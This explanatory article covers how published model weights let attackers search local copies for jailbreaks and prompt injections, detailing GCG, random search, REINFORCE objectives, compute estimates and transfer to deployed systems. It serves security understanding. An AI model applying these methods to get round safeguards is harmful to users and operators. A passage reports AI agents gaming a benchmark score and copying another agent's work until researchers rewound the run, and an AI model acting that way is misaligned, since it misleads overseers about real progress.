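# How publicly released weights let attackers simulate a model exactly to find exploits

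## What does an attacker gain by holding a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of what it can do depends on its weights, a file of learned numbers that often has many billions of entries. Developers of closed models keep this file on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, because its developer publishes the file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

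Most people who download a model have ordinary reasons, including research into its safety, but an attacker gets the same file. How useful that file is to an attacker depends on a few facts about how these models compute their answers.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a small program splits it into tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so a sentence becomes a list of integers. The model accepts any list of these integers, including ones no person would ever type, and an attacker can search through those too.

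*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes a deep neural network as a series of nested functions, F(x) = fₙ(θₙ, fₙ₋₁(θₙ₋₁, … f₁(θ₁, x))). Each layer f transforms the output of the layer beneath it using its own weights θ. Training sets these weights, which then stay fixed. An attacker who has the architecture (the list of functions) and the weights therefore has everything that determines how the model maps an input to output probabilities.

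Those probabilities are for one token at a time. For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes a logit, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines as the unnormalised score of a possible next token. A standard formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the text before it.

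A gradient measures how much an output would change for a small change in each of the numbers that feed into it. Developers use gradients during training to decide which way to adjust each weight. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input instead. For a simple linear classifier with score g(x) = w·x + b, that gradient is just w, so the attacker can read directly from the weights which features to change and in which direction. In a deep network, a single backward pass through the layers gives the sensitivity of the output to every part of the input. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can, so for language models the gradient only suggests which substitutions are worth testing.

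### Terms for attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which a user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which a third party works against the user. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to write limericks. A user who words a request so that the model writes one anyway has found a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the user asks for a summary of a web page, but an attacker has planted a line on the page telling the model to reply in limericks, and the model does.

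An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that the attacker adds to the limerick request to change the response. It is found by search and often looks like gibberish to people. If the same suffix works for limericks about cats, taxes and the sea, it is a universal attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack works. These two measures can differ widely. If an attacker tries 50 different limerick requests ten times each and every request succeeds exactly once, the ASR is 10% by attempt and 100% by request. The ASR also depends on what counts as a success. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of harmful instructions that the model answers appropriately instead of rejecting, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.

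If the developer never released the limerick-refusing model's weights, the attacker can download a different model that also refuses limericks, find a suffix that works on it, and try that suffix on the target. The downloaded model is called a surrogate, and the attack transfers if the suffix also works on the target.

### Levels of access

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of the system they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes which techniques each level of access permits. The paper is about auditors, but an attacker with the same access can use the same techniques.

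| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Only the model's outputs | Write inputs and compare replies; search by trial and error; try out attacks found on other models | A chat service, or an API that returns text alone |
| Grey-box | Outputs plus some partial signals, most often token probabilities or logits | All of the above; use the probabilities to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt | An API that also returns token probabilities |
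| White-box | Weights, internal activations, gradients and all probabilities | All of the above; compute gradients; alter the model's internal states; retrain it; copy it | An open-weight model on the attacker's own machine |

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a white-box attacker who can modify any of a model's components or parameters and run it locally. This description fits anyone who has downloaded the weights and has enough hardware.

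Papers use these labels inconsistently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, defines the levels by what the attacker knows. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, which a file of weights does not contain, and one of its grey-box attackers knows the architecture but not the weights. Nasr and colleagues call access to logits a form of black-box access, while Park and colleagues call an attack that uses token probabilities grey-box. "Black-box" success rates from different papers may therefore be for attackers with quite different information.

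### What a local copy provides

Of the things an attacker gains from a model's weights, researchers discuss gradients most, since providers of closed models do not normally share them. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate a gradient by sending many slightly different inputs and measuring how the scores change. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the simplest version of this method needs a separate query for each of the 784 pixels to produce one estimate. Casper and colleagues describe such methods as inefficient versions of what white-box access gives trivially. How much gradients help in attacks on language models is less settled. In late 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient-based attacks on these models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly.

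Exact probabilities may matter as much. A black-box attacker mostly learns that an attempt failed. With the weights, the attacker can write down the reply they want and compute how likely the model is to produce it. Suppose an attempt raises that likelihood from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Sampled replies would almost certainly all be refusals both before and after, but the computed likelihood shows a hundredfold improvement, so the attacker knows to keep going in that direction.

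Holding the weights also makes it easier to run many trials. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each in a standard run of GCG, a 2023 algorithm that uses gradients to search for adversarial suffixes. That is 256,000 evaluations for one 20-token suffix. An attacker who runs them on their own hardware pays only for the computing. A commercial service would receive them as strange requests, charge for each one, and slow them with rate limits. Papernot and colleagues noted in 2016 that making many queries also makes an attacker easy to detect.

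Besides allowing more attempts, holding the weights lets an attacker work in secret, because even a handful of requests to a hosted model can leave a record. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, monitor them for misuse and ban those who break its terms. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody can do this centrally for open weights. Defenders mostly lose warning, since failed attempts on a hosted model would reveal an attack while it was still being developed, and attempts on a local copy are hidden from them.

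The attacker also controls the whole context. In a hosted product, the operator writes part of it, usually a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), but on a local copy the attacker writes all of it. The attacker can even write the opening of the model's answer and have the model continue from there, a technique known as prefilling. The attacker also chooses how the software picks tokens and whether to run a safeguard model, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs for harmful content. This control lets the attacker change one thing at a time and see its effect.

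Finally, the copy never changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and reverted to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way. An attacker's results on the copy therefore remain valid months later, and no patch will undo the work. But if the copy stands in for a deployed system, the operator of that system can move to a newer model and leave the attacker studying an old one.

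### Three possible targets

If an attacker only wants harmful output and doesn't care where the model runs, the local copy is itself the target, and an attack that works on it is enough. The attacker may not even need a jailbreak, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) until it stops refusing. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

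Other attackers want something that only a particular deployed system can give them, such as access to a mailbox through an office assistant that reads incoming mail and can send replies from its owner's account. Removing the refusals from a private copy of the model doesn't give them that access. But if the assistant runs on published weights, an attacker can develop a prompt injection privately on the same weights and send only the finished version. The simulation matches the weights exactly, but it may not match the system prompt, filters, connected tools and other parts of the product, and these can matter a great deal. Park and colleagues kept the attack and the model fixed and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary personality descriptions unrelated to safety. One attack on Llama-2-7B went from succeeding on 2% of requests to 58%. A different attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from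 54% to as little as 2%.

An attacker targeting a closed model has no copy of it and must work on a surrogate. All the gains listed above then apply to the surrogate, and they help against the real target only if the attack transfers. Attacks do sometimes transfer. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of the previous year, came from running a white-box search on an open model and using the result on the closed one.

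Strictly speaking, simulation means studying a stand-in because the real system is out of reach, or because probing it would be slow, expensive or easy to detect. Attackers don't need a stand-in for their own copy of a model, but one is useful for attacking another person's assistant or a closed model. Its usefulness then depends mainly on how well it predicts the real system's behavior.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

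Security engineers have long advised one another to assume that an attacker has a copy of the system. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, including one that a cipher should not need to be secret and should remain secure if the enemy obtains it. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version, which is that security must rest on the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Designers don't have to publish a design, but they should build as if it were already known.

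Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they argue that researchers should test defences for language models against attackers who know the defence and have plenty of computing power. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue for studying white-box attacks because these test a system against the worst case. The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a cipher's users can quickly change the key after a leak, while a published model has no small secret part that its developer could replace. People also disagree about whether keeping weights secret adds much protection.

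### Surrogates before language models

The idea of practising attacks on a stand-in model comes from older work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In 2004, researchers showed that they could craft messages to get past simple spam filters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups independently found in 2013 that using gradients was an effective way to craft inputs that fool classifiers, including neural networks.

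*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; posted 2017) describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. It compares an attacker who has perfect knowledge of the detector with one who knows only what type of classifier it is and which features it uses. The less informed attacker collects similar files, preferably labels them by querying the real detector, and trains a "surrogate classifier" on them. The attacker then searches for a file x that minimises ĝ(x), the surrogate's estimate of how malicious x looks, while keeping x within a set distance of the original file. This search can reach regions with little training data, where the surrogate's score is a poor guide to the real detector's. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the search towards files resembling legitimate ones.

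Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a surrogate need not closely imitate its target. They made tiny changes to images so that a network misread them, and called the altered images adversarial examples. They split a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in half and trained separate networks on each half. Images altered just enough to fool one network every time fooled a network of the same design, trained on the other half, only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the images fooled the second network 43% of the time, against 2.7% for random noise. So two networks with no training images in common shared some weaknesses, though far from all. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow,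 Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks and derived a much faster way to compute the changes from a single gradient.

Papernot and colleagues turned this into an attack on commercial services. They uploaded the digit images to MetaMind, which trained and hosted classifiers for its customers, and got back a service that returned only labels. To build a surrogate, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked the service to label them, trained a network on the answers, and used that network's gradients to generate new images where its output was changing fastest. Six rounds of this, each doubling the set, took them to 6,400 images. The resulting network read only 67% of digits correctly. Yet when they altered 10,000 test images to fool it, MetaMind's classifier misread 78.72% of them. Starting from 150 digits out of the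 standard test set gave a better surrogate and raised the rate to 84.24%. With an even simpler surrogate, logistic regression, they got a classifier hosted by Amazon to misread 96.19% of altered images and one hosted by Google to misread 88.94%.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to different kinds of classifier and found that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every type tested except decision trees.

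These rates are high partly because any wrong digit counted as a success and the attacker could adjust every pixel. A jailbreak is harder because it has to produce a coherent reply to a particular request, using an input made of discrete tokens, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to language models, although the procedure still can be. Papernot and colleagues had to train their surrogate on labels obtained one query at a time, and the result only approximated the target. Published weights give the attacker a finished model to practise on, and if the target product runs on those same weights, the attacker no longer needs to approximate the model inside it.

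## How is a local copy searched for exploits?

Until 2023, people found jailbreaks for language models mostly by hand, trying scenarios and wordings until one worked. Automated searches did badly, largely because tokens, unlike pixels, don't allow tiny changes. Some research groups reported that they couldn't find reliable attacks this way at all. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) got an automated search to work on open models. Many later methods build on their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

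GCG starts from a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and replaces one token at a time.

### The loss

A search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues use the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen opening that agrees to the request, and they look for a suffix that raises it. For the earlier model that refuses to write limericks, the opening could be "Sure, here is a limerick about cats". They hope that a model which has started by agreeing will usually go on to do the task. Targeting a particular limerick word for word would be less useful, because almost any limerick would do and others may be far more probable to begin with. A suffix fitted to one poem about cats would also be of little use for a request about taxes.

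The target opening repeats the request so that the search favors suffixes that don't change what is being asked. If the target were just the word "Sure", the search could succeed with a suffix that amounts to "never mind, tell me a joke", and the model would tell a joke instead of answering the original request.

The quantity to lower, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening:

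L(s) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here s is the suffix, x is everything else the model reads before it answers (the system prompt, the request and the chat formatting), and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the opening. If an opening had three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its overall probability would be 0.01 and the loss would be about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Each time the loss falls by 2.3, the opening becomes ten times more likely.

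Computing this loss takes only one forward pass (one run of the text through the layers). The attacker already knows the opening, so the model doesn't have to generate anything, and the pass gives the probabilities of all the opening's tokens at once.

### One step of GCG

Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in a single token. GCG uses the gradient to choose which neighbours to test with a forward pass, because testing all of them to find the one with the lowest loss would take about 640,000 passes for a single step.

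A token enters the model as a one-hot vector, which is a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this list by a table of weights to get the numbers that the layers work on. Nothing in that multiplication requires the entries to be exactly 0 or 1. One backward pass can therefore compute, for every position in the suffix, how the loss would respond if each of the 32,000 entries rose slightly. Call these responses g. Replacing token a with token b lowers a's entry from 1 to 0 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so the predicted change in the loss is

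ΔL ≈ g_b − g_a

The current token a is the same for every candidate at a given position, so GCG can rank the candidates by g_b alone. In the 2023 experiments, it kept the best 256 at each of 20 positions, giving a shortlist of 5,120 substitutions.

The prediction extrapolates from a slight change to a complete swap, and it is often wrong. So GCG draws 512 substitutions at random from the shortlist, makes each one in its own copy of the suffix, and computes each copy's true loss with a forward pass. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix. Suppose the gradient predicts that "teapot" in seventh place will lower the loss by 1.5 and "violin" by 1.3. If "teapot" actually raises the loss by 0.2 and "violin" lowers it by 0.6, GCG ranks "violin" above "teapot".

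GCG picks among candidate token swaps by their true loss, so the gradient used to propose them can be fairly rough. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaving the rest of GCG unchanged.

GCG is greedy because it takes the best candidate at each step and never plans ahead. The loss can still rise from one step to the next, because GCG moves to the best of the 512 copies even if all of them are worse than the suffix it already had.

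### One suffix for many requests

To get a universal attack, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests and looks for a single suffix that lowers the total. The attacker can add up losses over several models too:

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(tⱼ | xⱼ, s)

where m runs over the models, j runs over the requests, and tⱼ is the opening that agrees to request xⱼ. The steps stay the same, except that GCG now ranks substitutions by the summed gradients and picks the winner by the summed loss. Zou and colleagues limit the size of each gradient before adding it, which keeps any one request from dominating. They also start with a single request and bring in the next one only when the suffix works on those already in the set. Using all the requests from the beginning gave worse results.

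Summing gradients over several models is simplest when the models share a tokenizer, because the gradients then refer to the same list of tokens. Attackers hope that a suffix that works on several models won't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them, and may also work on a model they can't inspect. This had some success against closed models in 2023.

### The size of the search

With 20 positions and 32,000 choices for each, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. The 256,000 evaluations in a standard run cover about one suffix in 5 × 10⁸⁴. The search can only succeed if working suffixes are very common or if the loss helps guide the search towards them. Both are probably true to some extent, since cruder searches also work well.

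The computing needed for the search can be estimated from the number of weights and tokens. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote attack algorithms, counts two arithmetic operations per weight for every token in a forward pass and four more per weight in a backward pass. For a model with 7 billion weights and 100 tokens per evaluation, including the formatting, the request, the suffix and the opening, one evaluation takes 2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² operations. Checking candidates takes 256,000 evaluations, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 500 gradients, one for each step, add only about 2 × 10¹⁵, less than 1% of the total.

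A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of the rated peak of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip, would finish in an hour. Measured times vary a lot. The original GCG code took roughly two hours per prompt on A100 and A6000 chips, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). *SALSA* (2026) reports about six minutes per prompt for GCG on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a model with nearly twice as many weights as the one in the estimate. Better code probably accounts for some of the difference. For example, the text before the suffix is the same for every candidate, so a program can process it once and reuse the result.

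The computing needed for the search grows in proportion to the model's size and the length of the text, so a model with 70 billion weights needs ten times as much as one with 7 billion. A universal suffix built on 25 requests can need up to 25 times as much as a suffix built on one, because each candidate must be run through the model once per request. But the attacker only has to build the suffix once, and can then add it to as many requests as they like.

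Attackers can also do much of the computation in advance by training a program to write suffixes. AmpleGCG, a method from 2024, trains such a generator on suffixes from successful GCG runs. *SALSA* reports 3.46 seconds per prompt for a later version of AmpleGCG and 0.041 seconds for its own generator. The two generators had the same success rate on two open models, and *SALSA*'s was three percentage points lower on another. These times exclude training, so they understate the total time per attack, especially when the generator is used for only a few attacks.

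### White-box results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used it to produce one suffix from 25 harmful requests, then tried that suffix on 100 others. It worked on 98% of the new requests on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, which a person sometimes had to judge.

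They also searched for a separate suffix for each request and, as a harder test, for inputs that made the model output an exact harmful string. For comparison, they ran AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that is nearly the same as GCG. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests substitutions only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

| Model | Test | AutoPrompt | GCG |
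|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Exact string | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B | Separate suffix for each request | 95% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B | One suffix, held-out requests | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact string | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Separate suffix for each request | 45% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | One suffix, held-out requests | 35% | 84% |

Vicuna was so easy to jailbreak that the choice of search algorithm hardly mattered, except when the goal was to make the model output an exact string. The choice did matter on Llama 2, where a small change in how the search allocated its tests more than doubled the success rate of a universal suffix. Surprisingly, a universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes tailored to individual requests, perhaps partly because the search for it used much more computation.

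These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because later researchers got much lower rates when they ran GCG separately for each request and had a fine-tuned Llama 2 model judge the replies. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 36% on Llama-2-7B and 10% on Llama-3.1-8B, with a safety-minded system prompt. Some of the difference comes from the judging. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a common shortcut, checking only how a reply begins, substantially overstates success compared with having GPT-4o judge the reply's meaning. It also finds that GCG succeeds less often on larger models.

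### The opening as a proxy

GCG lowers the loss on a target opening, but the attacker wants the rest of the answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B in which GCG found a suffix that made the target opening more than 60% likely. This was close to ideal by GCG's measure, but the model gave the opening and then completed the answer harmlessly.

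The loss seems to help rule out hopeless suffixes, but it is a poor guide for choosing among promising ones. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) plots the loss of many suffixes for Vicuna-13B against whether they worked. Suffixes with a high loss usually failed, but among those with a low loss, the successes and failures overlapped. *Don't Say No* (2024) follows GCG through 500 steps, sampling 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and found that the suffix with the lowest loss didn't have the highest success rate.

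An attacker with the weights can aim at the whole answer instead. Geisler and colleagues have the model write replies during the search, let a judge model give each reply y a harmfulness score R(y), and look for the suffix that maximises the expected score:

maximise over s: E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x, s)

The score itself has no simple gradient with respect to the suffix. They get around this with REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning that needs only the scores and the gradients of the replies' log probabilities:

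gradient ≈ Σₖ (R(yₖ) − R̄₋ₖ) ∇ log p(yₖ | x, s)

where R̄₋ₖ is the average score of the other replies in the sample. Replies that score above average push the search towards themselves, and replies that score below average push it away. Each step uses up to four replies, including the original target opening and the most likely harmful reply found so far.

On 200 harmful requests, with GCG's other settings unchanged, this raised the success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. The same judge model was used in the search and the final count, so some of the gain could come from replies that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Geisler and colleagues checked random examples and saw no systematic problem of this kind.

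A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. *ECHO* (2026) keeps the search procedure, computing budget and target model (Llama-2-7B-Chat) fixed, and changes only how the search scores a candidate. Scoring by the likelihood of an agreeable opening led to about a third of the harmfulness that scoring the full reply did, even though the opening-based method used the model's internal probabilities and the full-reply method used only text.

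A low success rate for GCG can mean that the model is robust, or just that the search used the wrong target.

### Searching without gradients

Geisler and colleagues also tested how much the gradient contributes. On Llama 3 8B, they replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with substitutions chosen uniformly at random. With the same rule for picking the winner, random substitutions did worse, so the gradient carries some information. But random substitutions with the new harmfulness-based rule beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, which suggests that the rule for picking the winner mattered more than how candidates were proposed.

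*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a random search that uses no gradients. The attacker puts the request into a handwritten template and adds a suffix. At each step, a program randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix and checks the probability that the reply will start with a particular word, such as "Sure". It keeps the change only if the probability rises. The search can run for 10,000 steps.

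On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone worked on none of 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the responses, and only its top score counted as a success. Adding the random search raised the success rate to about 50%, and starting the search for hard requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one raised it to 100%. On Llama-3-Instruct-8B, the search raised the rate from 0% to 100% without needing suffixes from other requests.

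Random search needs only grey-box access, but a local copy still makes it easier because a hosted service can be noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed randomness, and got varying probabilities back. Such noise can hide the effect of a small change to a suffix when that effect is small. Random search still worked on GPT-4 Turbo, but less efficiently. It also needs only forward passes, so an attacker running it locally avoids the memory a backward pass would use.

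Boreiko and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten open models, with the same 300 requests and the same judge. On average, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests and the template with random search on 89%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 10% and 97%. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, random search took a median of 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per request, about a tenth of the estimate above for a full GCG run, partly because it stops once it succeeds.

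The random search had the help of a template and GCG didn't, so this result doesn't show that gradients are useless for text. *Claudini* compares the two search methods alone, without templates, using equal compute to try to make five open models output ten random tokens. GCG ended with an average loss of 4.43 per token and random search with 12.33, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 84 and 1 in 226,000 for each wanted token.

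The gradient helps a great deal in making a model output a random string of tokens, which is about as far from its natural behaviour as an output can be. Agreeing to a request is much closer to what the model would do anyway, so a good template nearly achieves it and a crude search can do the rest. That would help explain why Nasr and colleagues think poorly of gradient attacks.

### Search algorithms written by AI agents

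Researchers have altered nearly every part of GCG since 2023, and by 2026 there were more than 30 variants. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists methods that change the target opening, the starting suffix, the penalty for refusals or where the extra tokens go. Its own method changes how several short searches share their results. Combining and tuning these variants takes a lot of trial and error, and *Claudini* uses AI agents to do that work.

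The agent in most of the experiments was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The researchers gave it code for 33 earlier methods, the results each had achieved, and a script that scored any new method under a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. In each round the agent read the results so far, wrote a new algorithm to search for attack strings, ran it, and used the outcome to plan the next one. A run lasted about 100 rounds or more. The agent never wrote attack strings itself, and the researchers scored its algorithms on targets it hadn't seen.

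gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is an open-weight safeguard model from OpenAI. On 40 held-out queries to it, the best earlier method succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best methods from two separate agent runs succeeded 75% and 80%.

The other main test was prompt injection. The agents developed their algorithms on the random-token task, using three small open models. The researchers then ran the finished algorithms against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. An attack succeeded if the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of doing what its user had asked, so the test needed no judge. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 instructions. The best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, had tried 100 configurations of each of 25 methods.

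The algorithm carried over to the new model, but each attack string still came from a fresh search on Meta-SecAlign's own weights. Each search had a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, about three times the GCG estimate above, which was for a model a tenth of the size.

The agents' algorithms didn't beat earlier methods on every model. On the random-token task, their two best algorithms had an average loss of 1.85 over five models, against 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. But on Llama-2-7B, one of the models used in development, those two algorithms had losses of 4.17 and 4.49, while ordinary GCG with tuned settings had a loss of 3.05. An attacker targeting one model would still do well to try several methods on it.

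The library of earlier work helped a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it had only GCG and an internet connection, and 0.12 when it had the full library. With the library, the best loss for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 6.03 to 1.06. Without it, Claude found one relevant published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

This fits what the agents did when they had the library. Most of the progress came from merging parts of two or more published methods and then tuning the result. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. Claude and Kimi K2.6, an agent from another developer, independently arrived at the same combination of two existing methods. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. However, it treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, because the set-up made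 them run a complete attack to test each idea, where a human researcher could have tried something smaller first.

The agents also needed some supervision. Late in one run, after it had stopped finding legitimate improvements, Claude began to cheat on the score by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and starting each search from the previous best result. The training loss fell sharply, but the methods did no better on held-out targets. GPT-5.5 found that it could place the wanted tokens in the input at the start, which lowers the loss without improving the search. In a later run, it looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same machines and began to build on them. The researchers had to stop it and rewind the run.

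All of these algorithms require gradients, so an attacker can run them only on a model whose weights they hold. The algorithms also work directly on token numbers, so when *Claudini* converts the winning suffixes for Meta-SecAlign into ordinary text, some may not split back into the same tokens. This doesn't matter on a private copy, where the attacker can enter the token numbers directly, but someone who plants text on a web page has to rely on the victim's tokenizer to reproduce them.

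## How closely does the copy predict the deployed system?

A product can differ from an attacker's private copy of its model in more ways than how its tokenizer splits an attack string. The weights fix the output probabilities for a given list of tokens, apart from small rounding differences. They don't determine which other tokens the product adds to the input, how its software picks a token from the probabilities, or how it processes the reply before anyone reads it. The attacker has to find out these details, guess them or average over the possibilities.

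### What a deployed product adds

| Part of the product | Can the attacker know it? | What the attacker can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's) | Usually, since developers normally publish it with the weights | Test the few likely variants |
| System prompt | Rarely in full | Guess its gist from what the product does, and test under many plausible versions |
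| Tools and retrieved text | In part; product documentation often lists the tools, but other people's mail and files are private | Fill the context with realistic stand-ins |
| Sampling settings | Sometimes; many APIs let the user choose them | Average over many sampled replies |
| Reduced-precision weights | Sometimes, if the provider states the format | Test the common formats |
| Filters | Only if the operator uses a published safeguard model and the attacker learns which one | Little, without probing the live product |
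| Updates | Not in advance | Nothing, without probing the live product |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models perform differently from one provider to another, and that differences in templates, serving software and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory) would explain this. An operator may also have fine-tuned the weights, in which case the attacker's copy only approximates the deployed model.

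Updates are hard to allow for because they don't reliably make a model safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested successive releases of a closed model. The rate of confirmed attack success fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the point release that followed. For one family of attacks, which try to persuade the model in a single message, the rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63% between the last two releases. An attacker who has studied one version of an open model faces the same uncertainty when the operator moves to the next.

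### Why the same weights give different outputs

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same weights often give different replies to the same input.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. The sums inside a language model can have thousands of terms, and BF16, a common number format for these models, keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

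Researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition changes from run to run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its many parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that this misses the main cause. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results down to the last bit. It then multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and got different numbers for that row.

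A server processes many users' requests in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can add up whole rows by itself. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, so a user's reply can depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *LLM-42* (2026) also trace the variation to batching.

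This variation can be removed. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary by Morph, which sells code-editing models, Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, but all 1,000 matched once the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. Morph puts the overhead at about 34%. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still described the problem as present in production systems.

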